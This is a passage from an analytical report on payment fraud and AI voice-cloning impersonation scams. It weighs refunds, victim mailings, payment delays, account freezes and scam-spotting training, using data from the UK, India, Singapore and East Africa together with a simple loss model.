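Refunds help victims, but their effect on crime is disputed. An independent review found that the UK policies reduced fraud losses in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), whose headline puts the fall at £73 million. This seems to conflict with the 19% rise in 2025, but the two figures may cover different periods and kinds of loss, or the review may have compared actual losses with what it expected without the policies. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report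 2026* (2026) argues that reimbursement is not stopping the fraud. UK Finance has an interest in that conclusion because it represents the banks that pay the refunds and wants social media companies to do more.

The Payment Systems Regulator has seen no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious because they know they can get a refund, though this is a common objection to refunds. The regulator's finding is plausible for impersonation scams, since someone who thinks her son is in danger isn't calculating her chances of a refund.

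Reuters describes the UK as the only country that mandates refunds for these scams. Singapore assigns losses to banks and phone companies according to whether they carried out specified duties. Jones and colleagues list Singapore and the EU among the places whose rules cover only certain scams, such as impersonation, and note that current schemes apply only to domestic payments.

### Preventing the next loss

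Someone who has paid once is likely to hear from scammers again, because criminals trade lists of people who respond. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) analysed the customer databases of four American mail-fraud operations. These recorded about 1.4 million victims and 11.9 million payments, an average of between eight and nine payments each, though the victims who paid most often raise this average. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the research, reports that older victims paid more often and lost more.

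In the earlier illustration, debunking overtook prebunking only at the fifth encounter with the same scam. That many encounters would be rare for most people but may be normal for the people on these lists.

A randomised trial with the US Postal Inspection Service tested whether telling victims what had happened would stop them from paying again. Inspectors intercept envelopes addressed to known scammers and later return them to the senders with a yellow sticker but no explanation. The trial used 2,253 return addresses from these envelopes, after excluding those that could not receive mail.

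One group received a letter telling them that they had sent money to a scam and that others might target them, and explaining how to recognise such mail. A second group received the same letter and a brochure inviting them to become "fraud fighters", followed by four more mailings two weeks apart, including a thank-you card and a newsletter with stories about scams. The control group received only their returned envelopes.

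*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign reduced repeat victimisation by 5 percentage points over four months. If the campaign had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) puts the relative reduction at 22%. Together, these figures would mean that about 23% of the control group paid again, compared with 18% of those who received the campaign.

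This evidence is unusually good because the researchers observed payments in the mail rather than relying on victims' memories. It also supports debunking, since the letter corrected a deception after people had paid. The later mailings prepared them for the next deception.

The result may understate the campaign's effect. The last mailing went out in early May and monitoring ended in July, so some of the payments counted were made before people had received all the mailings. However, the inspectors couldn't see payments that victims made by phone or online, and a longer follow-up might have shown the effect fading. Langton and colleagues had planned to monitor payments for six months to a year, but the airport post responsible for intercepting the envelopes fell vacant.

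Applying this to cloned voices requires extrapolating in several ways. The scams were mostly fake prizes, lotteries and psychic readings. A quarter of households answered a survey, and of those respondents, 63% were over 70 and only 9% said they had not finished high school. Langton and DeLiema call for future research to test the approach against scams by phone, text and social media, and suggest that a campaign may work best through the channel the scammers use. For people who can't read a newsletter, the equivalent would be a series of calls or visits. Scheibe and colleagues' phone warnings to past victims, described earlier, suggest that this could work.

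### When the rescuer is another scammer

Victims who want their money back are easy to approach with a false offer of help. *Why Scammers Target Victims of Previous Fraud for Their Next Score*, a page by the American bank Synovus, describes scammers who pose as law firms or as agents of the FBI's complaint centre. They may claim to have already recovered some of the money, then use its supposed return to defraud the victim again. The first scam can also use the hope of compensation. In the Korean script that Kim and colleagues used, the fake investigator tells targets that the state can compensate them if they prove they are victims.

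Scammers who pose as police and offer to recover a victim's money could sound more convincing by using AI to copy the voice of the officer who took the original report. Victims can still check by ringing the police station on a number they already trust, and they can refuse to pay anything before getting their money back.

Follow-up calls are harder to design than this advice suggests, because a genuine officer who calls a victim about a recent loss sounds like a recovery scammer. When fraud lines take a report, they could tell the victim how they will make contact and that they never charge a fee or ask for a PIN. They also have to keep reports secure. Jones and colleagues point out that criminals often return to victims with offers to recover their money, and a leaked list of complaints would show them whom to call.

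How officials speak to victims also matters, because a victim who feels blamed may prefer to deal with the friendly impostor. When Langton and colleagues tested the American materials in interviews, many people said they would be embarrassed to receive them, but most said they would also be grateful that someone was looking out for them.

### What works without reading, and where recourse is weak

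| Measure | What the target has to do | Can it work without reading? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning during a call or chat | Notice the alert and stop | Yes, if spoken, but current designs need a smartphone | Small simulations |
| Name check | Compare two names | Only if the phone reads the name aloud | Before-and-after figures |
| Delay on a first payment | Wait, and ideally call someone | Yes | Little on impersonation |
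| Freezing stolen money | Report at once | Yes, by phone | Individual cases and one pilot |
| Reimbursement | Make a claim | Yes, if staff take it by phone or in person | Most covered losses repaid in the UK |
| Repeated mailings to victims | Read them | No | Randomised trial |

The best-tested measure for changing behaviour also depends most on reading. Delays, freezes and refunds require much less of the target. People could use them on a basic phone if the provider offers a voice line, but they would still need to know that help exists. In the Ugandan trial, about ten times as many untrained people said they had lost money to fraud as appeared in the regulator's records of fraud complaints.

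Automatic checks by banks require no action from customers, but Chang and colleagues warn that systems which look for unusual payments may exclude people with little or no transaction history, who are common among new users of digital finance. A first large payment could be a school fee or a scam, and the system has no past behaviour to compare it with. If the bank blocks too many legitimate payments, people may return to cash.

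Many poorer countries would find it difficult to copy the British refund rule, which needs payment firms that can afford to repay customers, staff to handle claims and an independent body to settle disputes. A small mobile money company facing unlimited claims might decide that poor or inexperienced customers are too risky to serve. Consumer groups cited by Jones and colleagues want governments to prevent this. A lower cap, or a duty to refund only when the company fails to carry out a required check, might be a more realistic start.

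Debunking is also more useful where victims can recover their money. In the UK, a woman who learns a day later that a call was fake can still expect her money back if she reports it. Where nobody has to repay her and no one can freeze the account, learning this can only help her avoid paying again, so preparing her before the first call matters more. Countries with small budgets can still make some improvements. Jones and colleagues suggest that banks begin with a shared list of staff to contact about fraud, or put officers from different banks in one room, before anyone builds an automated tracing system.

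## Which approach holds up as the number of scams grows?

The best way for a country to divide a small budget among lessons, corrections and fraud desks depends partly on how many scams its people will face. Each new scam makes more work for fact-checkers and investigators, but a recorded lesson costs the same however many fraudulent calls its listeners later get.

### How many scams there are, and how many use AI

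In IPA surveys cited by Bird and Mazer, 61% to 86% of East Africans who use digital finance said someone had tried to scam them in the past year. In Uganda, 61% reported an attempt and 9% had lost money, $22 on average. These surveys count people rather than attempts, so they don't show how many attempts a typical user faces in a year.

The figures below are for complaints about financial cyber fraud in India. The yearly figures come from Millennium Post, and those for the first half of 2026 come from Outlook Money's *Cyber Fraud Complaints Continue To Rise; Maharashtra Records Highest Losses*.

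| Period | Complaints | Reported losses (billion rupees) | Average per complaint (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 262,000 | 5.5 | 21,000 |
| 2022 | 694,000 | 22.9 | 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1.31 million | 74.7 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 1.92 million | 228.5 | 119,000 |
| 2025 | 2.40 million | 225.0 | 94,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 1.27 million | 101.8 | 80,000 |

In India, complaints rose about ninefold between 2021 and 2025, and losses about fortyfold. Part of the rise probably reflects better reporting, because the country launched its system for reporting such fraud only in 2021. Since 2024, complaints have kept growing but losses have not. ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* (2026) credits the authorities' real-time intervention.

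Reported scams are declining in Singapore. Malay Mail (2026) reports that cases fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses from S$1.11 billion to S$913.1 million. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that cases fell a further 14% and losses 18% in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Growth is therefore not inevitable, at least in a rich city-state with strong enforcement. But the government has no estimate of how many cases go unreported, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Measures to Address Underreporting of Scam Cases* (2025).

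Global totals are even rougher. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes INTERPOL, which calls that figure for 2025 "one estimate" and warns of significant under-reporting.

Authorities measure the share of scams that use AI even more poorly. In August, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI enabled 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, based on a survey of 36 member countries. The figure covers all cybercrime, including ransomware and sexual extortion, so it does not measure the share of scams that use AI, let alone the share that use cloned voices or faces. In the same announcement, INTERPOL described African police forces' readiness for AI as "alarmingly low", so it is doubtful that they can reliably tell when criminals have used it.

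Singapore's police don't track AI impersonation. Identifying it would take detailed forensic work, which may be unnecessary for the investigation and may be inconclusive, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026). India's crime records bureau doesn't keep separate figures either, according to FinTech BizNews' *Rs54.89 Bn Saved In Over 17.82 Lakh Complaints* (2025). The calculations below therefore cover scams in general, and applying them to AI impersonation is an extrapolation.

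### A simple model of losses

If a person faces N scam attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success costs L on average, the expected yearly loss is N × p × L. This is only an illustration, and the values of p below are assumptions. With ten attempts, a 1% success rate and a $22 loss, the expected loss is $2.20 a year. That is close to the Ugandan survey's figure of 9% of users losing $22 each, which averages about $1.98 per user.

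Training lowers p for the people it reaches, so it saves coverage × effect × N × p × L. If a lesson reaches half the population and cuts p by a fifth, it prevents 10% of losses. If N rises tenfold, the lesson still prevents 10% of losses, so it saves ten times as much money at the same cost.

A correction prevents losses only when scammers reuse a fake that fact-checkers have exposed, and only among people who see and believe the correction before they pay. Suppose fact-checkers can expose 200 fakes a year, and each correction prevents a tenth of the payments that fake would have brought in. If 400 equally popular fakes are circulating, corrections prevent 5% of losses. If there are 4,000, corrections prevent 0.5%, unless someone hires more fact-checkers.

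Some fakes are more popular than others, which makes corrections more promising. If the 200 most successful fakes brought in 80% of the money, correcting those would prevent 8% of losses, however many minor ones appeared. Fact-checkers would then do better to look for the fakes that reach the most people than to check tips in the order they arrive. This wouldn't work for one-to-one calls, because no single call reaches many people.

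Recovery depends on staff. A fraud desk that can trace 1,000 cases a month could handle every case if victims reported 1,000, but only a quarter if they reported 4,000. In India, however, the share of reported losses that banks put on hold seems to have grown along with the number of complaints, so capacity must have grown too. *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026) gives totals that imply banks held about 15% of reported losses from 2021 to 2025. In the first half of 2026 they held 29%, according to Outlook Money.

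In those six months, officials still forwarded only about 23% of complaints to banks for action (286,000 of 1.27 million). The reports don't explain why. Many people may have complained too late for a freeze to help, or officials may not have had time to forward more.

Freezing money also does not mean that victims get it back. By May 2026, Indian authorities had frozen 107 billion of the 644 billion rupees that people had reported losing since 2021. Victims had received 3.2 billion, or 3% of the frozen money and 0.5% of the losses. Singapore's "recovered" total for the first half of 2026 was S$97.7 million, about 24% of reported losses in that period, but it too refers to money that police had frozen, not money returned to victims.

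The model therefore favours training as N grows, provided p, L and the effect of the lesson stay the same.

### How many trained people would still lose money?

Training that cuts p by a fifth also cuts expected losses by a fifth, but people who face many attempts will probably still lose something. The values of p in the table, 1% without training and 0.8% with it, are assumptions.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one loss, untrained | Chance of at least one loss, trained | Average number of losses, untrained | Average number of losses, trained |
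|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 55.2% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 91.0% | 3 | 2.4 |

The chance of avoiding any loss is the chance of resisting every attempt. For an untrained person facing 100 attempts, that is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%, which leaves a 63.4% risk of at least one loss. To bring that risk down to the 9.6% that an untrained person faces over ten attempts, a lesson would have to cut p by about 90%, and none of the trials described here came close to that.

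The Ugandan trial measured the share of people who lost any money. In a place with many more scams, the lesson would reduce that share by much less than a fifth, even if it worked just as well against each scam. An evaluator who counted only victims would conclude that the lesson had stopped working. Measuring the number of losses or the amount lost would avoid this mistake.

The table also assumes that everyone is equally easy to deceive. Suppose instead that a tenth of people fall for 10% of attempts and everyone else falls for none. The average p is still 1%, but after 100 attempts only about 10% of people will have lost money, about ten times each. The American mail-fraud victims who paid between eight and nine times on average suggest a mix of these two patterns. If a few people account for most of the losses, intensive help for known victims could prevent more losses than a general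 campaign, and a growing number of scams would strengthen the case for it.

### When is it worth making people more suspicious?

The loss formula leaves out the harm done when people reject genuine messages. In the Kenyan trial, a minute of tips raised the share of scams people caught by 8 percentage points and the share of genuine messages they rejected by 9 points. If a missed scam and a rejected genuine message do equal harm, the tips do more good than harm only when scams make up more than 9/17, or about 53%, of all messages.

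A missed scam usually does more harm, so the answer depends on how common scams are:

| Share of messages that are scams | How many times as costly a missed scam must be |
|---|---|
| 1% | 111 |
| 5% | 21 |
| 20% | 4.5 |

Tips for spotting scams become easier to justify as scams become more common, because a suspicious person is more often right. This weakens the usual objection that crude warnings are a poor use of money. If one message in five were a scam, most people would probably accept occasionally missing a notice from their bank to catch more fraud.

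The figures are too imprecise to set a threshold. Kubilay and colleagues say they are more interested in the direction of their effects than the size. Among participants they paid for correct answers, the tips raised rejection of genuine messages by 7 points instead of 9, which lowers the multiple at 5% from 21 to about 17.

At a loss of $22, a multiple of 21 means the tips are worthwhile only if ignoring a genuine message costs about $1 or less. The actual limit is lower, because someone who mistakes a scam for a genuine message doesn't always go on to pay. If one such mistake in ten led to a loss, the limit would be about 10 cents.

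When people ignore messages, it can harm others too. Kubilay and colleagues point out that governments and charities use text messages to support health and farming, and these messages work only if people read them. They also cite a survey in which 71% of self-employed Kenyans said they limited their use of digital finance because they worried about fraud. As scams increase, people become more suspicious of legitimate services, whether or not anyone runs a campaign.

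Institutions can reduce this burden by making genuine contact easier to recognise. Singapore's main banks now send an in-app notification when they phone a customer, so the customer can check that the call is real. Police there plan to test a single recognisable number prefix for their own calls. The prefix would help people with basic phones, but it is a weaker signal than the notification because scammers can fake caller ID.

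### Checking the Ugandan estimate

Bird and Mazer estimate that offering the Ugandan training game nationally would prevent 160,000 to 205,000 cases of fraud a year among 11.4 million mobile money users, saving $3.5 million to $4.5 million at $22 a case. They put the yearly cost at about $30,000 if phone companies waive their charges and about $789,000 at commercial text-message rates. The benefits would be 117 to 150 times the cost with free delivery and 4.4 to 5.7 times the cost at commercial rates.

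The lower figure of 160,000 cases comes from applying the trial's result, a fall of 1.4 percentage points, to 11.4 million people. This is a cautious estimate for a whole year because the trial's question covered six months.

However, if the 1.4 points apply only to people who played the game, the estimate should count only the 72.7% of users expected to finish it. That would mean about 116,000 fewer cases and $2.6 million in savings, roughly three times the commercial cost.

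The larger problem is that the trial paid people about $0.54 for completing both levels. Paying 8.3 million people that amount would cost about $4.5 million, as much as the most optimistic estimate of the savings, so neither published cost can include the payments. The players would keep this money, so it is not wasted, but someone has to provide it. Without payments the programme would be much cheaper, but fewer people would probably finish.

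Free delivery also mostly shifts a cost to the phone company, which gives up the income. Carrying the texts probably costs the company much less than it charges for them, so the ratio for society as a whole is probably between 4 and 150. At 18 minutes each, 8.3 million players would also spend about 2.5 million hours, so the savings would be about $1.40 per hour of their time.

Even so, the game could still cover its costs if the trial overstated its effect. At commercial rates and without payments to players, it would break even by reducing the share of victims by only 0.3 percentage points. Bird and Mazer estimate that adapting it to another country would cost only $20,000 to $35,000. If scam attempts doubled while everything else stayed the same, the savings would double but the costs would not.

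The estimate does include one cost that grows as the game succeeds. Bird and Mazer expect it to lead to about 114,000 more fraud complaints a year. The 0.36-point rise in the trial would give about 41,000, unless that rise covered only part of a year. Either would mean a lot of extra work for a regulator.

Nobody can make the same calculation for corrections, because no study has measured how many payments they prevent.

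### Lessons that fade

The model assumes that the effect of a lesson lasts, but the American trial suggests that the effect of a single lesson is gone within six months. Bird and Mazer write that the effects of tips and warnings fade within months. Among the work they cite is the Kenyan study by Kubilay and colleagues, but that study tested people within minutes of the tips, so it is not evidence on whether the effects fade.

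Suppose a lesson cuts p by 20% at first and the effect halves every six months. The average cut would be about 11% over the first year and 3% over the second. Repeating the lesson every six months would keep the average at about 14%, if each repeat restored the full effect. The cost of training therefore rises with the number of years but not with the number of scams.

The Ugandan result allows for some fading, because the survey came six to nine months after the game. The effect in the second year is unknown. The estimated yearly savings would continue only if people kept playing the game or receiving reminders.

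Frequent scams might help a lesson last longer, because each one people recognise lets them practise. Or they might wear people out, as some of the Pakistani interviewees described. No trial has compared how long a lesson lasts in places with many scams and places with few.

Singapore is testing a way to refresh the lesson. From March to August 2026, automated callers phoned volunteers and acted out scams based on the scripts of criminals who pose as officials. About 5,000 people had taken part by late August. The Singapore Police Force reports that participants learned practical steps to protect themselves, but gives no figures on whether they resisted later scams. Automated calls would suit places where many people cannot read, and the caller could easily pose as a relative in trouble.

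### Scammers who adapt

Training lowers scammers' takings, and they may respond by trying more people. If everyone's p fell by a fifth, scammers could restore their income by making 25% more attempts. That used to require more staff, but INTERPOL (2026) warned that AI systems can now plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns on their own. Scammers could also make fewer attempts, since some scams may stop being profitable when fewer people fall for them. Trials that train a small share of a country's users cannot detect either response, so the benefit of training a whole population could be smaller or larger than the Ugandan result suggests.

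Scammers may also concentrate on people without training. A trial would then overstate the benefit to society, because some of the losses that trained people avoid would shift to untrained people.

Singapore's figures give a rough idea of how scammers change methods. Cases in which a caller posed as a friend fell from 1,052 in the first half of 2025 to 353 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, impersonation of friends, relatives or colleagues on social media and messaging apps rose from 397 cases to 587, of which 391 came through hijacked WhatsApp accounts. Even if the whole increase came from scammers switching channels, it would offset only about a quarter of the decline.

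The new version is harder to spot because the message comes from the friend's own account. Advice to be wary of unknown numbers doesn't help. But victims typically discovered the fraud when they checked with the friend, so calling before paying would have exposed it.

Scammers adapt to bank controls too. Police in Singapore continue to see scammers posing as officials who ask victims to deposit cash at machines, or who send someone to collect cash and valuables. A delay on a first online transfer does not prevent these collections.

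Scammers routinely adapt to corrections, as the long run of fake videos of India's finance minister showed. They find it harder to replace the bank accounts that receive the money than to make new videos. In a Singaporean trial, police gave banks the details of accounts linked to scams, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. Sharing these details is a kind of correction addressed to banks instead of the public, and it can stop payments to the same account whatever story or face the scammers use.

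### Better fakes

More convincing fakes would raise p. If p rose from 1% to 1.25% and the training still cut it by a fifth, trained people would be as likely to be deceived as untrained people were before. The training would save more money than before, even though it would look as if it had failed.

Lessons on how to spot a fake probably don't meet that condition, but a habit of calling back after every unexpected request for money is more likely to.

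In March, INTERPOL also put AI-enhanced fraud at 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. This figure doesn't justify raising p in the model, because INTERPOL's announcement doesn't explain the calculation. Profits could be higher because fakes deceive more people, because each victim pays more, or because attempts cost less.

### Where the money goes: broadcast and one-to-one scams

The type of scam matters as much as the number. Lokmat Times reports that investment schemes accounted for 77% of the money lost in India in 2025, according to provisional figures. Another 8% was lost to "digital arrest" scams, in which criminals pose as police on a call and tell the target that they are under arrest. Investment schemes often begin with a broadcast advertisement, while digital arrest is one-to-one, so most of the losses may involve material that fact-checkers could expose. The share lost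 to investment schemes is a crude proxy for this, since many of them begin with a private message, and the figures don't show how many scams of either kind used AI.

In Singapore, the split is more even, with investment scams taking 41% of the money in the first half of 2026 and impersonation of officials taking 22%. Scams in which criminals posed as friends, relatives or colleagues by phone or on social media took about 1%. The average loss was S$2,319 for a call from a fake friend and S$66,643 for a fake official. If the pattern is similar elsewhere, a campaign that concentrates on cloned relatives will address the most upsetting scams but only a small part of the money. But a small theft can be just as damaging to a poor household, relative to its savings.

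Corrections can therefore help against broadcast scams, but they cannot keep up with a rise in one-to-one scams. INTERPOL (2026) said in October that synthetic-media crime, once mainly a threat to public figures, increasingly targets private citizens, and that a small amount of online content is enough to copy a face or voice. It gave no numbers to support this. If it is right, growth will come largely from calls and messages that never reach fact-checkers, and AI will let criminals produce them on a scale previously possible only with advertisements.

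Payment delays apply to both kinds of scam, and the inconvenience they cause depends on how many payments people make, not on how many scams they face. For example, a rule that holds the first payment to a new recipient for some hours would delay the same number of honest customers whether scammers made a thousand attempts or a million.
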